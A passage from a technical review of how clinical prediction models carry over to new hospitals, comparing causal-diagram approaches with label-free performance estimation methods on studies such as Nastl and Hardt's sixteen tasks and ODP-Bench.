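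In the APOE example, a forecaster who also knew that 30% of the new population were carriers could reproduce the disease rate of 17.6% with a factor of about 1.67. The predicted risks would then be 42% for carriers and 7.3% for non-carriers, much closer to the truth than the unchanged risks.

### A dementia diagram and its simulated patients

Fehr and colleagues (2023) tested the theory on a more realistic diagram in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*. They based the diagram on a search of the medical literature for causal links among 17 variables related to cognitive impairment. They then compared it with records of 1,737 participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American research study, and used the mismatches and their own expertise to add 13 arrows. They fitted equations to the resulting diagram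 and used them to generate artificial patients.

The researchers created four new settings, each by changing one thing. They lowered the average age from about 73 to 35 in the first and to 65 in the second. In the third, they cut the share of APOE ε4 carriers from 47% to 5%, and in the fourth they changed the mechanism that sets levels of tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's. They trained models on the direct causes of impairment, on its direct effects (such as brain volumes and memory-test scores), or on all the variables.

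In the setting with an average age of 35, logistic regression (a standard statistical model) gave these results:

| Model's inputs | Rise in average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Direct causes | 0.009 |
| Direct effects | 0.300 |
| All variables | 0.031 |

A rise of 0.300 means that the predicted probabilities were wrong by another 30 percentage points on average. When the tau mechanism changed, the error rose by 0.014 for the model using everything and didn't rise for the model using causes. In the setting with fewer APOE ε4 carriers, the model using causes and the model using effects differed by only 0.008.

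When the tau mechanism was changed, and when the average age was 65, the AUC of the model using effects rose by 0.03, while that of the model using causes hardly changed. Van Amsterdam's theory predicts the reverse for a pure change in case-mix, but these changes weren't pure, because age, for example, influences other variables as well as impairment. The models using all the variables had a higher AUC than those using only causes in every setting, so restricting a model to causes makes its calibration steadier but its ranking worse.

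The most extreme figure, 0.300, comes from the least believable setting, in which the average age was 35. ADNI enrolled people aged 55 to 90, so the equations had to extrapolate. They produced a young population in which 68% were cognitively impaired and 47% had a history of alcohol abuse, compared with 1.5% in the original setting. When the average age was 65, calibration barely changed for the models that used causes or all the variables.

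More importantly, Fehr and colleagues simulated the patients in both the source and the target settings from their own diagram. If they had drawn an arrow the wrong way, the simulated data would have contained the same error, and the forecast would still have come true. They chose this design so that mistakes in the diagram wouldn't affect the comparison, and they had no real data from other settings.

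The simulation does test whether the theory holds for ordinary algorithms trained on limited data, and the results were mixed. Random forests and boosted trees, which are more flexible models, were poorly calibrated from the start, and their calibration changed noticeably in the new settings even when they used only causes of the outcome as predictors.

### Many methods and few comparisons

Researchers have proposed many other ways to make clinical models carry over to new settings. Of the 18 papers in Ploddi and colleagues' review, 12 rely mainly on data and 8 rely on causal knowledge, with 2 counted in both groups.

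Several data-driven methods give more weight to source patients who resemble those in the target. These methods typically assume covariate shift and overlap between source and target. Other methods train on varied data from many places and need no data from the target. The causal methods depend on a correct causal diagram.

Few of these methods have undergone a demanding test. In one such test, Reps and colleagues (2022) combined models from several healthcare databases and evaluated the result on a database left out of training. The combined models ranked patients better than single ones but were still poorly calibrated. Ploddi and colleagues call for researchers to compare the methods on both simulated and real data.

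More recent work has improved the advice without making that comparison. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, recommend drawing a "causal map" before building a model. They work through three cases, including a model that predicts whether patients with heart failure will return to hospital.

In that case, the training hospital admits only severely ill patients. Patients with asthma may be there because of it, while those without it must have had worse heart failure to be admitted. Asthma therefore appears to protect against heart failure. At a community hospital with looser admission rules, that pattern weakens, and a model that relies on it will make mistakes.

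The map shows that asthma is a risky input before anyone has data from the second hospital, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the model will lose. Butler and colleagues discuss another case, in which some clinics prescribe a dementia drug earlier than others, and say it is hard to know whether the loss will be large enough to justify dropping the input. They also think a change in case-mix alone is the exception in healthcare, because several things usually change at once. None of their three cases includes a forecast checked at a new site.

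### Forecasts made in advance

A registered forecast is a dated, public statement of how a model will perform at a named hospital, made before anyone has seen the results there. A search of preprints found no registered forecast based on a causal diagram, but the search wasn't exhaustive, so one may exist. The sepsis stress test described earlier compared a forecast with results from a real second hospital, but it used past records.

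*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) comes closest to an advance commitment. Pike trained models to predict deaths in intensive care using 7,762 patients at one Boston hospital, then tested them on 43,878 patients at 204 other American hospitals. Pike fixed the groups of inputs before looking at results from the other hospitals. The first group consisted mainly of each patient's latest measurements, the second added trends in those measurements, and the third added how often and when staff had taken them. But Pike didn't register a numerical forecast, and the data were old records.

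Causal reasoning suggests that trends should carry over to other hospitals better than the timing of measurements, because trends reflect the patient's body, while timing partly reflects local habits. The results were consistent with this. At the other hospitals, adding trends raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.82, and adding timing gave no further benefit. With later patients at the Boston hospital, timing had raised the AUC slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. The models that used timing were also more sensitive to which measurements were missing. When Pike deleted the last 12 hours of measurements, their log loss rose by 0.032 more than when the same number of measurements was deleted at random, compared with 0.007 for the models that used only trends.

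But in a follow-up analysis, Pike trained the models on the other hospitals and tested them on the Boston patients. Timing now improved predictions, even when the training set was no larger than the original one. Pike suggests that training on a variety of measurement habits may make timing useful at other hospitals. A forecaster who had marked timing as unreliable would therefore have been wrong about the models trained on many hospitals, despite being right about those trained in Boston.

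## Do the causal assumptions hold in real data?

The causal assumptions often fail in real data, at least the simple one that a model that uses only the causes of the outcome will hold up better in a new setting. In a comparison on 16 prediction tasks, such models never beat ordinary ones. The comparison did not test selection diagrams, which are harder to check because they combine claims that data can refute with others that someone has to assume.

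### Sixteen prediction tasks

The case for using only causes rests on a theorem about worst cases. If the target differs from the source only through changes to the inputs, however large, then no model has a lower worst-case error than one that uses all of the outcome's direct causes and nothing else.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether this helps in practice. They used 16 tables of survey, school and hospital records, each with a natural division into source and target settings, and sorted the features by how they relate to the outcome. In the diabetes task, where source and target are groups of people of different race, the 25 features included:

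- 4 *causal* features, which almost certainly influence diabetes and which diabetes can hardly influence: sex, education, former smoking and marital status.
- 17 *arguably causal* features, made up of those four and others whose influence is plausible or may run both ways. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
- 6 *anti-causal* features, which diabetes influences, such as high blood pressure and heart disease.

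They trained about 42,000 models for the main results, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed to withstand shift. They tuned and chose the models on source data. In the eight tasks with enough source settings, they also tried five causal methods, including IRM, which was also in the coloured-digits test.

In all 16 tasks, the models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy in both source and target, within the margin of error. With one exception, their accuracy fell no more from source to target than the causal models' did, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less. None of the causal methods improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

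Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, used the same groups of features on eight of the datasets. Their averages for boosted trees show the size of the differences:

| Features used | Accuracy in source | Accuracy in target | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features. The other features added little, and for neural networks they slightly lowered average accuracy in the target domain.

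The exception in Nastl and Hardt's study was predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model's accuracy fell less. But that model predicted the more common outcome for every patient, so its accuracy was the share of patients with that outcome, which stays steady whenever the death rate does. Causal models did essentially the same in 7 of the 16 tasks. Those seven tasks show that a handful of causes can contain too little information to be useful, but they provide little evidence about whether causal mechanisms are stable.

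Two other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that causes are the safe inputs. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, models using only those features did no better in the source than always giving the same answer, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the target. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the target in all five.

The other result comes from predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task, and this was the only task where a few subsets clearly beat the full set. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether the student gets the answer right, so removing a cause made the model work better in the target domain. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for this.

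### Better predictors and better forecasts

Nastl and Hardt tested a way of choosing inputs, not a way of forecasting failure. They drew no selection diagrams to mark which mechanisms were likely to differ, and they didn't predict in advance which settings would cause trouble. Using a selection diagram also doesn't mean using only causes as inputs, since an effect of the outcome can be a safe input if its own mechanism stays the same. To test diagrams on these tasks, someone would have to draw one for each task, use it to rank several possible targets by expected loss of accuracy, and compare the ranking with the results. Each task had only one division into source and target, so the study also provides little evidence about the worst case, which the theorem covers.

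The results on these tasks contradict the common forecast that a model's accuracy will fall further because it uses features that are not causes.

In simple cases, we can calculate how large a shift has to be before dropping an input helps. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. Between source and target, the causes and one symptom each shift by t standard deviations of that variable's random noise. The other symptom is stable.

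| Model's inputs | Mean squared error in the target |
|---|---|
| The two causes | 1 |
| The causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| The causes and both symptoms | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The model with every input beats the model with only causes until t reaches about 2.4, and the model with the stable symptom until t reaches about 1.2. The model with only causes is never the best of the three. A diagram can identify the risky symptom, but the forecaster also needs a rough estimate of t.

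### A reply in defence of causality

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the 16-task result doesn't contradict causal theory. They re-examined three datasets where causal models had done especially badly, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome had changed. Many features labelled causal or arguably causal had some of the largest changes, including place of birth and race in the income data and age in the public health insurance data. For many of the other features, the relation barely changed, so a model that used every feature had plenty of stable inputs.

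According to Machlanski and colleagues, either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured factors were influencing both the features and the outcome. A third explanation is possible because, in theory, the outcome's relation to *all* its causes together is stable, but its relation to each one can change. Suppose that a disease affects 10% of non-smokers with a certain gene and 50% of smokers with it. If 20% of carriers smoke in the source and 60% in the target, the disease rate among carriers rises from 18% to 34%, although the mechanism is the same. A large change for one feature is therefore weak evidence that its label is wrong.

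The reply also includes a simulation in which causal features win:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a group of features described as non-causal, a and b are fixed, and s is 1 in the source. If s is also 1 in the target, the model with all the features does better. If s is −1 in the target, the relation between r and the outcome reverses, and the model with only x does better.

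Suppose that b·r and the noise each have a variance of 1 and that r is unrelated to x. The model with only x then has a mean squared error of 2 in both targets, while the full model has an error of 1 without the reversal and 5 with it. The full model has the lower error when s is above 0.5, so the relation has to lose more than half its strength before the model with only x predicts better.

This simulation is weak support for causal features. If the equation describes how the outcome arises, then r is also a cause of y, and changing s changes the outcome's own mechanism. If it describes only a correlation, then the researchers chose to make that correlation unstable and the other one stable. Either way, the simulation shows that unstable inputs do harm, but not that causes are usually the stable ones.

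In their reply, Machlanski and colleagues defend the theorem, which Nastl and Hardt never disputed, but concede that the results suggest "the assumptions of causal generalization do not hold". Nastl and Hardt also say that the assumptions are unlikely to be met in tables like these. The two groups disagree mainly about whether this is a flaw in the study. Machlanski and colleagues criticise the study for not checking that features were stable before using them. But this check requires outcomes from the target, and anyone who has those can measure the model's error directly.

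Reddy and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that hidden factors affect both the inputs and the outcome and differ between settings. For instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. Features that aren't causes can then help by standing in for the hidden factor, as they did in simulated data. The evidence from real data is weaker. They found every kind of shift in all eight datasets, but changes in both the inputs and the outcome's mechanism could produce the same pattern without any hidden factor. Some of the measurements must also be wrong, because in seven datasets the reported change in how the outcome relates to the inputs is about 2 units of information, and the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome is 1 bit.

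The mechanism that produces the outcome may also differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California. A selection diagram represents that difference as a node pointing to the outcome, and no choice of inputs removes it.

Some studies report benefits from causal methods. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a model that uses only direct causes and compares well with IRM and similar methods, but a version that used all the variables did better. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal structure to guide the construction of new features, but doesn't exclude every variable that isn't a cause. On American census data, its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from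 2014 to 2018. Both results suggest that causal knowledge is more useful as a guide than as a strict rule for excluding variables.

### Where a diagram comes from

Most causal diagrams come from experts and published research. Nastl and Hardt consulted both, but could still classify many features only as arguably causal, which put them in the wide group but not the narrow one. In the diabetes task, this was true of 13 of the 25 features. In the two tasks that used intensive-care records, 5 of the 7,491 features were clearly causal and another 1,440 were arguably causal.

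*Causal discovery* algorithms try to infer the arrows from data. Many look for variables that stop being related among cases that are alike in some other respect. The data rule out many diagrams but leave several possible, because different diagrams can imply the same pattern. For example, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are related overall but unrelated among cases with the same B.

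On Nastl and Hardt's data, these algorithms seldom found any causes of the outcome. PC, a standard method, found some in 4 of 14 tasks, and FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, did so in 1 of 14. Some of the results were implausible. For example, PC classified weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more likely a result.

Another approach compares several source settings. *Invariant causal prediction* (ICP) finds every set of inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in all the sources, and keeps only the inputs that appear in every such set. Nastl and Hardt tried it on six tasks, and it selected inputs as causes in one of them. When Kostin and colleagues applied it to gene activity data, it found no set of inputs with the same relation to the outcome in all the sources.

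Their skin cancer example shows how ICP can also mislead. If two source populations differ only in the first cause, every set that includes that cause passes the test. Only two of these eight sets are stable in the target, where the other cause and a symptom also shift. ICP returns the first cause alone, and the error of a model that uses only this input grows without limit as the shift grows.

### Testing which mechanisms changed

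Researchers can test the selection nodes one at a time once they have some target data. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) did this for two medical models in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. They wanted to know why a model that works about equally well for different patient groups in one setting may not in another.

Their test takes a causal diagram and asks, for each variable U, whether

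P(U | direct causes of U, source) = P(U | direct causes of U, target)

They first reweight the patients so that U's direct causes have the same distribution in both settings. If U's distribution still differs, its mechanism has changed, and they draw an arrow to U from the node that represents the setting.

The first model identifies skin conditions from photographs. The researchers trained it on 12,024 cases from two American states and tested it on 1,843 from Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 1 percentage point in the American data and 13 in the Colombian data. In their causal diagram, age and sex influence the skin condition, and all three influence the photographs. The tests found differences between the datasets at every level of the diagram. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of similar age and sex, 3 of 27 categories of skin condition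 differed in frequency. The photographs also differed between the datasets when patients had the same condition, age and sex. For example, in one group of older women, the median number of photographs per case was three in the American data and five in the Colombian data.

The second model predicts which intensive-care patients will stay longer than three days. The source was the general units of a Boston hospital and the target was its cardiac units. The tests detected changes in age and sex, other illnesses, and treatments, but not in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. The researchers think much of the change reflects the reason for admission, which the model did not include.

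Because so many mechanisms had changed, Schrouff and colleagues correctly predicted that making the model fairer in the general units would not make it fairer in the cardiac units. When they adjusted its predictions to equalise error rates across age groups, the gap in accuracy between age groups fell from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units but rose from about 7 to 11.4 in the cardiac units. They based their prediction on data from the cardiac units, including outcomes, so they were forecasting the effect of a remedy in a setting they had already observed.

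A negative result from such a test is weak evidence that a mechanism is the same. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital have a disease, compared with 13% of similar patients at another. With 400 patients from each, a standard test would miss the difference about three times in four. Schrouff and colleagues also compare only averages, so they would miss a change that makes a blood value more variable without changing its mean. They advise using the method to find possible problems, not to certify that a feature is stable. They describe their diagrams as illustrative, and an error in a diagram can make the test adjust for the wrong variables.

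### What data cannot refute

The claims in a selection diagram differ in how far anyone can check them.

| Claim | What could refute it |
|---|---|
| Neither of two variables influences the other, and they share no hidden cause | Source data in which they remain related after the analyst accounts for their recorded causes |
| An arrow points one way and not the other | Sometimes source data, more often an experiment |
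| No hidden factor influences both a treatment and its outcome | A trial in the same population that disagrees with the ordinary records |
| Two settings share a mechanism | Data from both settings on the variable and all its direct causes |
| A setting with no data yet will share the mechanism | Nothing until its data arrive |

The last row matters most for an early forecast. Kostin and colleagues point out that no amount of source data can establish that a set of inputs will be stable in the target.

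*Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) states the usual assumption, that no unmeasured variable both influences the outcome and differs in distribution between the two populations. An unrecorded gene that is equally common in both populations doesn't by itself violate this assumption, and neither does a difference in eye colour if eye colour doesn't affect the outcome. The forecaster therefore needs a reason to believe that each unmeasured variable either has no influence on the outcome or has the same distribution in both populations.

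Changes in a mechanism that nobody thought to mark are harder to guard against. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera and the diagram has no variable for cameras. Tests on target data may show that the photographs have changed, but until those data arrive, readers of the diagram can't distinguish the omission from a justified claim that nothing will change.

### Methods that need less knowledge

A few labelled cases from the target can replace some causal knowledge. Kostin and colleagues train a model on each plausible set of inputs, then use labelled target cases to discard the inaccurate models. The number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the good and bad models. Large shifts are the easiest to handle because they make the bad models obvious. In the skin cancer example, four labelled cases were too few for moderate shifts, but eight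 gave much lower errors.

*Transportability without Graphs* avoids the diagram by comparing a randomised trial in the source with ordinary records from the target. It looks for a set of variables Z such that

P(y | do(x), z) in the source = P(y | x, z) in the target

The two sides are equal if Z is s-admissible (it accounts for the relevant differences between the settings) and also removes the effect of hidden influences on who gets treated. The method computes the probability that the two sides are equal and gives no estimate if this is 50% or less.

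The method has to assume that the source trial and the target's records don't happen to have the same error. Suppose a treatment would cure 55% of patients in the target, but the source trial shows 60% because its patients were healthier. If doctors in the target also tend to give the treatment to healthier patients, the records there might show 60% too, and the two sources would agree on the wrong answer.

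The researchers tested the method on data from a marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers, after adding artificial differences that made every set of variables invalid. When the largest difference affected 29% of customers, the method rejected the full set of variables in all 20 runs, even with 50 customers from the experiment. When it affected 15%, the method rejected the set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 customers and 10 of 20 with 1,000. The method can therefore miss a small group for whom the result doesn't carry over. It is designed for treatment effects and needs outcomes from the target population.

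All of these methods also assume that both settings record the same variables, but real hospitals often record different ones. *Augmented transfer regression learning for completely missing covariates* (2026) deals with inputs that the target never records. It assumes that, among people with the same outcome and the same recorded variables, the missing inputs have the same distribution in both settings. Nobody can check this assumption in the target because the inputs are missing there. *Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites* (2025) allows sites to use different variables and measurement scales, but its assumptions also can't be verified from the observed data alone.

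*Causal abstraction* is a more general theory of how two causal models can describe the same system at different levels of detail. A map τ translates one model's variables into the other's, merging or splitting them where necessary. The translation is exact if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening. For example, suppose one hospital records two types of cholesterol and another records only the total. If the two types affect the heart differently, "raise total cholesterol by 10" has no single meaning in the first hospital's model, so no exact translation to the total exists.

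Felekis and colleagues apply this theory to transportability, but only when both settings have the same variables, the same causal diagram and a known list of changed mechanisms. Their map therefore doesn't yet solve the cholesterol problem. Its advantage is that it gives a range when no exact answer exists or when there are no target data. The user states how much the mechanisms might change, and the method calculates how much the answer could change.

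As a simple example, suppose each unit of a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points in the source, and the user allows this effect to differ by up to 0.5 points in the target. The predicted range for three units is then a fall of 4.5 to 7.5 points. If the true effect in the target were 1.2 points per unit, the fall would be 3.6 points, which is outside that range. In Felekis and colleagues' tests on simulated data and one ecological dataset, the ranges contained the true answer when the allowance was as large as the real shift required. Some of the general ranges were too wide to be informative, but the method gave much narrower ones when the user also specified the direction and size of the expected change.

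## Can unlabelled data from the new setting do the forecasting?

Unlabelled data from the target can forecast a model's accuracy to within a few percentage points for some kinds of shift, such as blurred images or a different scanner. For other kinds, the forecast is badly wrong, and often the error can't be detected from the data. This approach, called label-free performance estimation, needs only the finished model, labelled data from the source and inputs from the target, so a hospital could try it without a causal diagram.

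### Same inputs, different error rates

No method of this kind can work for every shift, because the same inputs are compatible with different outcomes. Suppose a model diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever and in nobody else. At the source clinic, 10% of patients have flu. A fever occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 10% of the rest, so the model's error rate is 10%. At the target clinic, half of the patients have a fever, and nobody there has been tested for flu.

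| What changed at the target clinic | Patients with flu | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flu became more common (label shift) | 50% | 10% |
| Fever became more common, and half of feverish patients have flu, as before (covariate shift) | 26% | 26% |
| Another virus is causing the fevers, and nobody has flu | 0% | 50% |

The model's only input is fever, so the target's records are identical in all three cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, without further assumptions, source data and target inputs determine a model's accuracy in the target if and only if they determine the probability of each outcome given the inputs there, P(y | x). Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model for the target.

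An analyst who knows the kind of shift can calculate the answer by reweighting the source data. The kind matters because the method for covariate shift is wrong for label shift, and vice versa. Under covariate shift, each patient's weight is p_T(x)/p_S(x), which is how common the patient's inputs are in the new setting divided by how common they are in the source. Under label shift, the weight is p_T(y)/p_S(y), and the analyst can work out the new disease rate from the inputs. In this example, solving 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.5 gives a flu rate q of 50%.

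### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most methods don't ask which kind of shift has occurred. They use the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives to its chosen answer.

The simplest method estimates accuracy as the model's average confidence on the target inputs, and it goes back at least to Elsahar and Gallé in 2019. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so this estimate is usually too high. In 2021, Guillory and colleagues proposed the *difference of confidences*, which starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence from source to target. That same year, Jiang and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start and estimated the error rate by how often the two models disagreed.

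Garg and colleagues introduced *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). It chooses a threshold t on the source data so that

P_S(confidence < t) = error rate in the source

and then estimates the target's error rate as P_T(confidence < t). The cases below the threshold don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong. Only their number has to match.

As an invented example, suppose a model is right on 80% of source images and has an average confidence of 90% there.

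| Algorithm | What it finds in the target | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Average confidence is 84% | 84% |
| Difference of confidences | Average confidence fell by 6 points | 74% |
| Disagreement | The two models disagree on 23% of images | 77% |
| ATC | 68% of images exceed the threshold that 80% exceeded in the source | 68% |

Garg and colleagues compared these algorithms on image and text benchmarks. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after they adjusted the models' confidence to match accuracy on source data.

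| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected again | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews by other customers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

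ATC did best in every row, but its error nearly tripled, to an average of 11 points, when the target contained subtypes of a class, such as breeds of dog, that were missing from training. An estimate with that much error is little help in deciding whether to use a model.

Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple problem with one reliable feature and one misleading feature. ATC's estimate stays correct in this problem however much the misleading feature's link to the label changes, because the model becomes less confident when the two features conflict, and that drop in confidence can be measured without labels. But ATC overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the target setting. The aspirin model from earlier has no reliable feature to conflict with aspirin, so its confidence would stay the same at the second hospital.

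### Agreement between many models

Comparing many models can also show when the method is unsafe to use. Miller and colleagues found that on many benchmarks, plotting models' target accuracy against their source accuracy gives almost a straight line. You can use this line to predict a new model's target accuracy, but you need target labels to fit it. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that for neural networks, the agreement between pairs of models, meaning the share of inputs on which both give the same answer, follows nearly the same line. Agreement can be measured without labels.

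The procedure is to measure agreement for many pairs of networks in both settings and fit

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale to make the points lie straighter. The analyst then puts a model's source accuracy into the same equation in place of its agreement. For photographs with artificial fog, Baek and colleagues found a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network that is right on 95% of clear photographs then has a forecast accuracy of 88% in fog. The line through the true accuracies gives 87%.

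Where the points lay on a line, the average forecast error was at most 2 percentage points. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the points were scattered, and the best line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy. A user could see the scatter in agreement without labels and so distrust the forecast.

This check is useful, but it relies on an observed pattern. Baek and colleagues note that there was no prior reason to expect the two lines to match, and for other kinds of model, such as random forests, they don't. Models can also share a mistake. If two models had both learned to treat aspirin as a warning sign, they would agree at the second hospital and both be wrong.

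### Twenty-nine datasets

Much of the early evidence came from photographs that researchers had distorted by computer. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 10 algorithms on 29 target datasets with a wider range of shifts, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by an algorithm's score and by true accuracy, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They called an algorithm effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7. This is a lenient standard for forecasting, because an algorithm that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 percentage points can still rank the models perfectly.

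| Target dataset | What differs from the source | ATC | Agreement | Effective algorithms, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial distortions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds of photographs | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals that supplied tissue images | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Only blond men, who were rare in training | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
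| CheXpert | Only chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The agreement method was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and ATC on 19, more than any of the other algorithms. Yu and colleagues think most algorithms did well on NICO++ because its shift mainly changes the inputs, not their relation to the label.

The worst results came from groups that don't fit an association in the training data. Most blond people in CelebA's training set are women, so models learn to confidently label blond men as not blond. To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues split a different image dataset by category, which creates subgroups without such an association. The average correlation for five algorithms was then between 0.64 and 0.79.

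Some algorithms also failed because the mix of classes changed between source and target. *Confidence optimal transport* gives a model a worse score the further its predicted mix of classes is from the source's true mix. On Waterbirds, where the target contains only waterbirds photographed on land, its correlation was −0.96. A perfect model would label every bird a waterbird, which is far from the source mix, so the algorithm would rank it near the bottom.

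Researchers also disagree about which signal to use. Deng, Tu and colleagues recommend the *nuclear norm* in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025). This number is calculated from all of a model's predicted probabilities, and it is high when the model is confident and predicts many different classes. They found it more robust than confidence alone, both for judging one model on many datasets and for ranking many models on one dataset. In ODP-Bench, however, it was effective on only 7 datasets. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may perform poorly when some classes are much more common than others, as healthy patients are in most medical data.

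### Calibrating one class at a time

Confidence methods are less reliable for rare diseases because models tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MOVAL, a tool that corrects confidence separately for each predicted class.

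Suppose a skin-lesion model calls 90% of source lesions harmless, with 98% confidence and 93% accuracy. It calls the rest malignant, with 70% confidence and 75% accuracy. On average, its confidence is 4 points too high. If the model calls half of the target lesions malignant, its average confidence falls to 84%, and subtracting 4 points gives an estimated accuracy of 80%. Correcting the confidence separately for each predicted class gives 84%, which is right if each kind of prediction is as accurate as it was on the source data.

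MOVAL applies this idea to several existing algorithms, including ATC, and averages the results of three methods. Li and colleagues tested it on three image-classification tasks and three tasks that involve outlining organs or lesions in MRI scans, with 6,572 test settings in all. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with that of the best existing method.

| Quantity estimated | Best existing method | MOVAL |
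|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, classification | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Sensitivity, classification | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| AUC, classification | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Overlap with the true outline, 2D scans | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Overlap with the true outline, 3D scans | 16.1 | 7.7 |

The error fell by 36% for classification accuracy and by about half for the outlines. (The paper's introduction gives a reduction of 43% for "real-world classification tasks".) But hospitals usually care more about sensitivity than accuracy, and sensitivity estimates that are off by 16 points on average can't show whether a model misses too many cancers.

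The tests were also mostly artificial. Of the 197 shifts in the classification tasks, 190 were computer-made distortions of small photographs, and 7 were collections of skin images from other institutions. Li and colleagues chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, and a hospital with a new task wouldn't know which to choose.

MOVAL was designed for *acquisition shifts*, in which the scanner or imaging protocol changes. For the best results, the MOVAL paper advises users to make sure that the patients come from a similar population and that doctors label the disease in the same way. But a new hospital may well have both a different scanner and different patients. For severe shifts, the paper recommends checking the estimate on a small labelled sample.

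### When doctors recorded only some outcomes

The methods so far take the source labels as given. In medicine, an outcome often exists only for patients whose doctor ordered a test. Ulichney and Coston correct for this and for covariate shift together, under four assumptions:

- Among source patients with the same recorded inputs, whether a doctor ordered the test is unrelated to the outcome.
- The outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in both settings.
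- Every kind of source patient has some chance of getting the test.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common in the target than in the source.

The target risk is then

R* = E_T[ μ(X) ] = E_S[ (p_T(X) / p_S(X)) · (D / π(X)) · ℓ ]

where μ(X) is the model's average loss among tested source patients with inputs X, D is 1 for patients with a test result and 0 for the others, and π(X) is the chance that a source patient with inputs X gets the test.

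Suppose a model errs on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. In the source population, 20% of patients are older, and doctors test half of the younger patients but only a tenth of the older ones. The error rate among tested patients is 5.7%, but it would be 8% if everyone were tested. If half of the target population is older, the error rate there is 12.5%. Estimating that rate by weighting the tested source patients requires counting each older patient 25 times and each younger one 1.25 times. Only 20 of every 1,000 source patients are both older and tested, so a few unusual cases could change the estimate a lot.

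The alternative is to fit a model of μ and average its predictions over the target's patients, but then any error in the fitted model carries over into the estimate. Ulichney and Coston's bias-corrected estimator combines the two approaches by taking the average prediction and adding a weighted average of the prediction errors on tested source patients.

If the fitted model put the error rate for older patients at 16% instead of 20%, the average prediction would be 10.5%. The error rate observed in the tested older patients would be 4 points higher than the model predicted. Since older patients make up half of the target, the correction would add 2 points and bring the estimate back to 12.5%. If the weights were also 10% too low, the correction would add 1.8 points, leaving the estimate 0.2 points too low. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it is small when both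 are small.

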